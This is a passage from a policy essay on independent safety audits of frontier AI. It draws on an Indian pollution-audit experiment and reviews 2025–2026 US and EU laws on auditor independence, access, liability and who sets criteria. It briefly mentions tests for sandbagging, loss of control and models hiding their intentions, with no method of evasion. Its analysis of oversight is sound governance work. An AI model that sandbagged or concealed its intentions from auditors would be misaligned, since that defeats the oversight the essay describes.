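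Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed group.

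The reform also reduced pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened plants with closure or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

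The result for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and the estimate falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. They think those readings were genuine, since the plants had a record of violations. They also tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

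Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

### How much of this applies to AI

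| Condition in Gujarat | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| The audited plants chose and paid their auditors | Companies usually choose the evaluator, but don't always pay |
| A second team could repeat a measurement with the same equipment | Possible for the network test, but not for a judgment about whether a model hides its intentions |
| Hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms | A handful of developers and a few specialised evaluators |
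| An audit took about three days on site | Evaluators need weeks or months to learn a company's systems |
| The regulator could close a plant that filed no audit | Deep access is still largely voluntary |

The conflict of interest carries over most clearly, and re-checks are the easiest remedy to copy. Suppose an auditor does 60 runs and scores five successful break-ins as failures. A second team that rescores 12 randomly chosen runs has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. But rescoring can't reveal that the auditor chose unusually difficult networks, so the second team should sometimes choose its own networks. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge their work.

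The last condition may matter most. Even in Gujarat, where closure was a possible penalty, roughly three in ten plants filed no report each year, and the reform didn't change that. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the comparison group were among those that didn't file. The worst AI companies would probably stay out of a voluntary audit scheme too.

### Remedies and what they cost

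Pooled funding would stop the auditee from paying the auditor directly. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to contribute to a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a levy on the industry, or payment by insurers, regulators or large customers. A levy of 0.1% on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, nearly six times METR's 2024 grant. If contributions are voluntary, however, the largest contributor can threaten to leave, which gives the auditors a reason to please it.

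Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits because they pay for losses, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer that owes at most $500 million loses no more in a $50 billion catastrophe than in a $500 million one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the evidence on payment models too thin to recommend one, but wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of the year.

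If a third party assigns the auditor, the company can't choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. A purely random choice would work badly in AI, since it might assign biologists to inspect a containment system. The third party could instead draw from a list of auditors qualified for the particular risk and appoint them for several years, so they have time to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year in such settings. Compulsory rotation alone is a weaker remedy. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but a plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another.

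A limit on revenue from any one client makes an auditor less afraid of losing that client. Other professions often set this limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If there are five frontier developers, an auditor can earn at most half its income from them under a 10% limit, and at most three quarters under a 15% limit. It would have to earn the rest elsewhere, perhaps by auditing smaller AI companies. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI might need a higher limit. Any limit should count free computing from a client at its market price, because the client can withdraw it as easily as a fee.

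A cooling-off period makes people who leave an AI company wait before auditing it, and makes auditors wait before taking a job there. The first wait keeps out recent employees, who know the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, if a long wait would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors but not lead the audit.

They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the auditee and require other team members to disclose theirs. This is difficult because former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice, and an ordinary index fund may hold shares in several AI developers. Shares in a competitor are also a problem, because an auditor who owns them could profit from an unfairly harsh report.

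Requiring lead auditors to sign their opinions costs very little. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. A signature also makes it harder for a lead auditor with no conflicts of interest to act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work.

None of these rules helps an auditor if the company can cut off its access. Contracts could give auditors access for a fixed term, list the grounds for ending it early, and require the company to publish its reason if it does so. Having several evaluators at each company, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its open letter, would also help, because if the company excluded one after a critical report, the others could say so.

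### Protection from lawsuits

An auditor with $5 million in annual revenue might publish a report that cuts a developer's market value by $2 billion. Even a lawsuit with little merit could bankrupt the auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where their work is most useful.

Independent researchers have been asking for legal protection for years. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers called for "safe harbours", rules that shield people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. The researcher Deb Raji said that one barrier AI auditors face is a lack of protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover security testing and that the law should explicitly extend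 them to tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

A safe harbour that is too broad, however, can leave victims with nobody to sue. Suppose criminals use a model that passed its audit to attack a hospital. The developer argues that it relied on the audit, and the auditor argues that it acted in good faith. If the law accepts both defences, the hospital bears the whole loss. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid this by protecting only auditors who follow established good practice, handle sensitive information properly and can show that they did so if there is a dispute.

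The law should also treat lawsuits by the auditee differently from lawsuits by victims. Broad protection from the auditee's lawsuits encourages auditors to report bad news, but extending it to victims' lawsuits would remove a reason to be careful before giving a clean report. A sensible rule would keep the developer liable whatever the audit concluded, and make the auditor also liable if it invented results, skipped required tests or hid a conflict of interest. A cap on damages for honest mistakes would let small auditors buy insurance.

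Companies can offer good-faith testers some protection without waiting for legislation, by promising in their contracts and on their websites not to sue them or suspend their accounts. Such a promise is useful, but unless it is legally binding, it offers the least protection when the findings are most damaging.

### The shortage of auditors

Critics of strict independence rules say the rules would leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. UK AISI was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

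METR has hired more researchers since then, but its funding still comes almost entirely from donors, including foundations, individuals and UK AISI. A small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. These funding sources protect METR from pressure by the companies it assesses, but the number of audits it can do depends on how much donors give.

The strictest conflict-of-interest rules could apply only to lead auditors. Applying them to everyone could cause a serious shortage. If there are 300 specialists and half of them recently worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one, a blanket ban would leave 150 to cover every company and every kind of risk. Five developers with three lead auditors each would need only 15 people with no such ties. Specialists who do have ties could work under them in limited roles and disclose their interests.

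Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics as auditors, since they have many of the necessary skills and might welcome the income. They would need cooling-off rules too, because they may want jobs at AI companies later. Good pay could also attract people from outside academia. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than the researchers needed, partly because it paid well.

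The Gujarat results also suggest starting with assignment by a third party, payment from a common fund and random re-checks. Together, these made the same audit firms report far more honestly, and they don't exclude anyone from the profession. Rules on past employment and shareholdings do reduce the number of available auditors, so they could apply first to lead auditors and extend to whole teams as the profession grows.

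## What current laws and accords require of audits and their criteria

No law that now applies to frontier AI combines the remedies that worked in Gujarat. Most of these laws don't require an audit, and companies normally choose their own auditors and may pay them. Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and that requirement begins in 2028.

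The laws and accords differ on whether a company must have an audit, what criteria the auditor judges it against, who writes them, what the auditor can see, and what the public can read.

### Frameworks without audits in California and New York

California set the pattern for other states with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which its governor signed in September 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), places the main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

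Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the statute's term for a safety framework. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights, uses outside assessors and handles risks from its own internal use of models. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which at least lets outsiders see when a commitment has changed. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it can comply without having involved any.

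A 2025 draft of the law would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing profession time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before it passed the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no audit requirement either. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York later amended the Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended version as using the same core template as California's law.

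### The annual audit in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with an audit requirement like the one California had dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

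The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. This is an advance because under the California template, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it follows its framework. But the auditor checks the company against the Act's requirements for frameworks, and those requirements list the topics a framework must cover while letting the company decide most of the content.

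Such an audit rewards modest commitments and can favour the company with the more dangerous model. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards for any model that takes control of more than 20% of networks, and another sets its limit at 5%. The first company's model succeeds on 12% and the second's on 7%, and neither company adds safeguards. The auditor would clear the first company and report a violation by the second.

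The Illinois rules on access are stronger. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains that the auditor gets the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones, under security protocols. An auditor who asks for the internal number behind the word "significant" in a public framework should therefore be able to see it. But a company could dispute whether each request is "reasonably necessary" and use up much of the year.

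Morrison Foerster also reports that the Act sets requirements for the auditor's competence and independence, and requires publication within 30 days. The published version is redacted. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the audit duty covers, $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue. Most developers will probably worry more about public embarrassment than about the fine.

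### California's two laws about auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to use them. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

SB 813 has changed so much that many descriptions of it are out of date. In its first AI version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence in lawsuits over harm the model had caused. A later version weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could rebut. In January 2026 the bill's author replaced that scheme with a state standards commission.

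By July the commission was to have seven members: two from AI businesses, an academic, one representative each for civil society and workers, the head of the state's accountancy board, and the attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that the commission would have published two kinds of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would have tested whether a system met state law, and an "advanced safety standard" whether it substantially exceeded the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

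The legislature removed the commission and both standards in August, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. It also narrowed the definition of an audit from an assessment of whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security to an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore meet the final definition without measuring what a model does.

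GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, below a summary that still describes the commission. The enacted text gives the job to the state's Government Operations Agency instead. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, including expertise, independence and the management of conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misleading audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

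These criteria apply to auditors. Applicants propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use on AI systems, so the state could approve two IVOs with different pass marks for the same risk. The agency might narrow such differences through its required working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A California expert group was also due to report in November 2026, early enough for the agency to use any advice on audit standards.

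No company has to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He also says it establishes independent evaluations of AI, but "a list of approved evaluators" would be more accurate. Developers have some reason to use these evaluators, because when someone sues over harm from an AI system, courts must treat an audit under the identified standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

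AB 1405 is stricter about who may call themselves an auditor. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of controls needed for compliance with California law without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", to the extent that appropriate ones are available. Such standards are available for ordinary information security but mostly not for sandbagging or dangerous capabilities, where the duty requires little of auditors until someone writes them.

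The law's independence rules are more specific. An auditor can't examine its own earlier work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the auditee in the past 12 months. Individuals can't negotiate for a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit. In an audit covered by this law, the METR team member who was in talks with Anthropic would have had to stop the talks or leave the team, whereas AEF-1 didn't require disclosure of such talks. An earlier draft of the law also barred auditors from joining the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but the final version doesn't, so they could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

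Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards. This avoids duplication, but those standards were written for a profession with little experience testing AI models.

AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access. They must describe any material gaps in their evidence or access, as they should, but they don't have to give the report to anyone except the auditee. A company could pay for an audit and learn that the auditor never saw its internal agents, without disclosing it to anyone.

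### The European Union's Act and Code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers must test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

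The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. Because there are so few specialists, companies may often need the second exception.

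The Code requires an evaluation rather than an audit, because nobody independent has to conclude whether the company met its criteria. The company also writes most of those criteria. It defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable, although the tiers must be measurable and the company must justify them and allow a safety margin. It must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

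Before release, the Code says evaluators should get "adequate" access, which researchers have tried to define using the access levels described earlier. The Code is more specific about access after release. Signatories commit to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, though each company still decides whose application to accept. They also commit not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators act in good faith and follow a responsible disclosure policy. These commitments would help with two problems from earlier sections, filters that hide what a model can do and the threat of lawsuits.

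Regulators get far more information than the public does. The European Commission's AI Office receives the company's framework and its report on each model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets only summaries, and only when publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Commission can also examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. The company doesn't choose the examiner, which makes this the closest any of these laws comes to Gujarat's assigned auditors. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois.

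### The White House accord and the federal bill

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

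A critic who runs an AI assessment firm objects that the accord defines neither the auditor nor the standard. The critic has a commercial interest in detailed rules, which would probably create work for such firms, but the objection matters regardless. One signatory could hire an accounting firm to confirm that its board committee met four times, while another could have specialists test its internal agents for six months. Both could announce that an external auditor had examined their controls, and the public would have no agreed standard for saying that one had done less than it promised.

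The accord could still be useful if the companies agree on a standard later. They have publicly accepted that an outsider should check them, so it would be awkward for them to argue that audits are impossible. But any company can leave the accord without penalty.

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. The bill imposes no duties unless it becomes law.

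*The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", a definition that even a lax framework could meet. Federal audits based on it would have the same weakness as those in Illinois unless another part of the law set a minimum standard, as the advocacy group ARI has proposed.

Nearly 30 countries have also backed a joint statement, but it is a declaration and can't oblige a company to hire an auditor.

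### What the laws allow companies and auditors to redact

Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules at least let readers see that something is missing and roughly why, and they preserve evidence for an investigation after an accident.

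These redaction rules are weaker than the four-part confidentiality test set out earlier. They give trade secrets the same weight as public safety. The company doesn't have to consider whether a less precise statement would do, and no outsider has to agree that a redaction is necessary. In Illinois the auditor can see the unredacted material, so at least one outsider can notice if the redactions change what a reader would conclude.

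Anthropic proposed a stronger rule in a June 2026 policy framework, which the California committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes. An independent evaluator would read the company's full risk report and publish a review of it, judging whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they were material. No American state requires this.

SB 813 applies nearly the same wording as SB 53 to the IVOs. Each must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods, and may redact trade secrets. Suppose an IVO passes any model that fails on ten networks in a row, and treats that number as a trade secret. The law would require it to say what kind of information it had removed, but readers wouldn't learn how easy the test was. The agency can prevent this by making publication of pass marks a condition of designation, and has until 2028 to decide.

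AB 1405 also allows auditors to redact trade secrets from the operating procedures that the state publishes, but this matters less than the lack of any duty to publish the audit reports.

### Do the laws set any thresholds of their own?

Only some of these rules check companies against their own frameworks. The Illinois audits largely do, and so does SB 53, though there the state does the checking. AB 1405 points to industry standards, SB 813 leaves the methods to the verifier, and the accord names no standard that its critic could find. In the EU, companies set their own risk tiers, but a regulator can reject the result.

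The numbers in these laws determine which companies and which disasters the laws cover. California's main duties start at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The laws give auditors no threshold for how likely a disaster may be before the company has to act.

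Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance per year that its model will contribute to such a disaster, and it fully complies with its own framework, which allows up to 2%. SB 53 sets no numerical limit that 1% would exceed. The EU's Code doesn't either, but the developer would have to justify its limit to the AI Office, which could reject the justification.

New York's proposed ban on unreasonable risk and California's proposed advanced safety standard would have directly addressed whether a model is safe enough, but neither became law. California's bill would have required a commission to write criteria for assessing whether a system had reached "a level of risk that is appropriate" for its purpose and its foreseeable misuse. That phrase alone is too vague to meet the accountants' rules for suitable criteria. Losing the commission mattered more than losing the wording, because the commission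 would have had to turn the phrase into criteria auditors could apply, publish them with their revision date, and review them every year.

In a June 2026 essay quoted in the same committee analysis, Amodei called for a more demanding system. He compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. He wanted mandatory third-party tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Such a law would need pass marks, which none of the instruments in this table supplies.

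| Instrument | Is an audit required? | Against what? | Who writes the criteria? | What access is guaranteed? | What is published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework | The company, on topics the law lists | None for auditors | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Much as in California | The company, on topics the law lists | None for auditors | Much as in California |
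| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The Act's requirements for frameworks | The legislature chooses the topics and the company writes most of the content | Reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones | A redacted version, within 30 days |
| California SB 813 | No | Methods that each IVO proposes | The state for IVOs; the IVOs for AI systems | None | The state's criteria for IVOs |
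| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Standards bodies and professions | None, but auditors must report gaps to the auditee | Details of the auditor, but not the audit report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No full audit; signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | The Act's duties and the company's own risk tiers | The EU chooses the main risks and the company sets the tiers | Adequate access for evaluators; more for the Commission | Summaries, where necessary |
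| White House accord | Promised, but not enforceable | Undefined, according to its critic | Undefined | No enforceable right | No enforceable duty |

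## Who should set the criteria

The laws set almost no pass marks, so somebody else has to. The usual candidates are developers, evaluators, standards committees, governments, licensed private verifiers and various kinds of board. Setting criteria involves at least five jobs, though people often argue as if it were one. An organisation that does one of these jobs well may be a bad choice for another.

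### Five jobs

| Job | In the network-attack example | What it takes | A poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | How likely may a model be to help a criminal break into a hospital? | Authority to decide for the people who bear the risk | A testing firm, which those people can't vote out |
| Turn the decision into a test | Up to fifty attempts at each of 59 secret networks | Technical skill and recent experience with models | A legislature |
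| Approve the test | Does it match what the decision-makers meant? | Independence from the test's authors | The authors |
| Accredit auditors | Which firms may run the test? | Inspectors, and the power to strike a firm off | Audit firms, which would be judging their competitors |
| Revise the test | What should change when attacks become cheaper? | Speed and a steady supply of evidence | A committee that meets twice a year |

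American nuclear regulation separates choosing an acceptable risk from testing whether reactors meet it. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members the president appoints, decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was 5 in 10 million a year.

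Nobody can measure a risk that small by counting deaths, so engineers use a substitute limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per reactor per year. Across about 95 reactors, that allows roughly one such accident a century. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets this limit, but the commissioners could not have chosen 0.1% over 1% by calculation.

In American finance, Congress requires listed companies to publish audited accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation, writes most of the accounting rules that auditors use as criteria. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for how auditors work and inspects audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees both boards. People who call for "a PCAOB for AI" are therefore asking for a body to supervise auditors, and someone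 else would still have to write the criteria.

### Developers and evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that developers should decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them, because developers know their models best. In its report on outside assessment, the Forum writes that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", so outsiders can complement their work but not replace it. It adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that nobody has yet written technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities.

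This knowledge matters for designing tests. In its advice on outside evaluations, summarised in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI emphasises that a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and budget it is given. An outsider who doesn't know which tools help most could write a test that is far too easy to pass. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests good questions for outside reviewers, such as whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or just skill at puzzles.

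Under the Forum's scheme, a reviewer who confirms a developer's results works within the developer's own framework. The reviewer could find that the company measured its results correctly against its 20% limit without asking why the limit isn't 5%. The objection in Fortune (2026) is that the organisations building the models are "also deciding what counts as passing", whereas Boeing isn't the only judge of whether its aircraft are ready to fly. Manheim and colleagues think the Forum could let the industry keep control of its own standards. The Forum can fairly reply that most of the expertise is inside the companies for now. That is a good reason to let developers help draft tests, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger other people should live with.

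Evaluators have seen several companies' models and can notice what one company's staff have stopped noticing. Some want to organise as a profession, as doctors and accountants have. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reports that researchers and auditors launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors that year, and that it planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification. One founder, Shea Brown, said that everybody talks about standards while neglecting the people who do the work, and that "those people need to be professionals". The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, wants policymakers to help by developing a framework of the skills auditors need.

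American accounting shows the risk of letting a profession regulate itself. Until 2002, accountants wrote their own auditing standards, and large firms reviewed one another. Around the time the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud, Deloitte finished a routine review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean report.

AI evaluators are also few and closely connected. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a post in which David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but in a field this small, a donor to AI safety groups may also have invested in a developer. Such connections don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but they would make it easy for a hostile politician to dismiss even an excellent rule written by METR alone.

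The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators could still design tests, but this body would decide who is competent to run them.

### Formal standards bodies

Standards committees have long experience getting rival companies and countries to agree. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which works on computing standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives each member country one vote and requires approval from two thirds of the participating members to pass a final draft. Trade law helps these standards spread, because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

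ISO typically takes about three years to agree on and publish a standard after it is proposed, and it reviews each published standard at least every five years. ISO published its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible for what, and contains no pass mark for any model.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they agreed to skip the usual final vote for drafts that pass a consultation and an earlier vote, aiming to finish in late 2026. These standards cover high-risk uses such as recruitment software, where the harms are fairly well understood. Standards for frontier models would probably take longer.

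NIST is trying to shorten the time it takes for a standards committee to get a first draft. In its Zero Drafts project, which began in 2025, NIST gathers public comments, writes a preliminary standard and hands it to a private standards body. It published an outline of its draft on AI testing in July 2025 and took comments until September. The project also helps people who can't spend three years on a committee but can read a draft and send in two pages of comments. However, the committee may change whatever NIST gives it, and the later stages still take as long as before.

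A standard proposed in late 2023 and published three years later would have been designed before developers sold agents that work alone for hours. Standards committees this slow suit material that changes slowly, such as definitions, record-keeping and the contents of a report, but they are a poor choice for deciding which attack tools a model should get.

### Governments

If a government sets the criteria, voters can remove it, and it can compel unwilling companies to take part. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, and related matters such as competition and data protection. They think that stretching old laws to cover new problems, as officials do now, causes more problems the longer it continues.

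In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Anthropic denied that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), the company said that rival models could do the same thing and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. The shutdown lasted nineteen days and ended after informal negotiations. The government acted quickly, but without a published criterion, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed a danger or just negotiated well.

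The American government has since made its methods more formal but not more public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an executive order that would give a group led by the National Security Agency access to models for up to thirty days before release. The White House says it will keep the group's framework secret. De Mooy accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle, but points out that export rules on encryption have long had public thresholds, such as key length, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The government could do the same for AI by announcing, for example, that any model that takes control of more than 5% of test networks gets a thirty-day review, while keeping the networks secret.

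The other common objection is that governments lack the expertise to set the criteria. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can examine models only under voluntary agreements. The UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that a government can hire good people if it pays for them, although the UK also relies on companies to give its testers access.

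In the United States, the more serious obstacle is political. In its national framework of March 2026, the White House told Congress not to create a new regulator and to rely partly on "industry-led standards", according to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer disagrees and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. An agency that one administration sets up could also lose its staff or its independence under the next, so a law would have to protect both.

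### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", which combine public and private control. The government sets a required outcome, such as a limit on how much released models may add to the number of successful cyberattacks. It then licenses several private regulators, and each developer must choose and pay one. Each private regulator designs its own tests and rules, and can lose its licence if its clients' models breach the limit.

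This approach is attractive because regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching the same outcome. One might test models on simulated networks, while another might study real attacks. The government would only need to know whether the outcome was met, so it wouldn't have to work out in advance which method works.

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a voluntary version with IVOs like those California plans to designate. Developers that join would get some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* calls this a "third-way solution" that would make AI "more accountable, trusted, and therefore widely used". Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that IVOs could separate factual questions about safety from political decisions about what to do.

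Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks competition would have the opposite effect. Verifiers would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. He adds that customers won't necessarily correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because they could be caught in a fire themselves, but someone who buys an AI service may prefer a lightly checked one with more features, because strangers bear much of the risk.

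The threat of losing a licence may be too weak to change this. Suppose a strict report would cost a verifier a client worth $10 million a year, and its licence is worth $200 million in future profit. If the government has a 2% chance of noticing a lenient report, leniency costs the verifier $4 million on average and saves it $10 million. If random re-checks raise the chance to 20%, the average cost rises to $40 million, more than the verifier saves. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

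Scholl considers assigning verifiers to developers at random, but objects that this would destroy the competition meant to improve the science. That seems too pessimistic, because randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat still competed for the accuracy bonus. AI verifiers could similarly earn more by finding weaknesses that other verifiers missed, so they would compete to be accurate rather than to please developers. But this works only where a second team can check the answer, which is possible for break-ins but very hard for a claim that a model has no hidden intentions.

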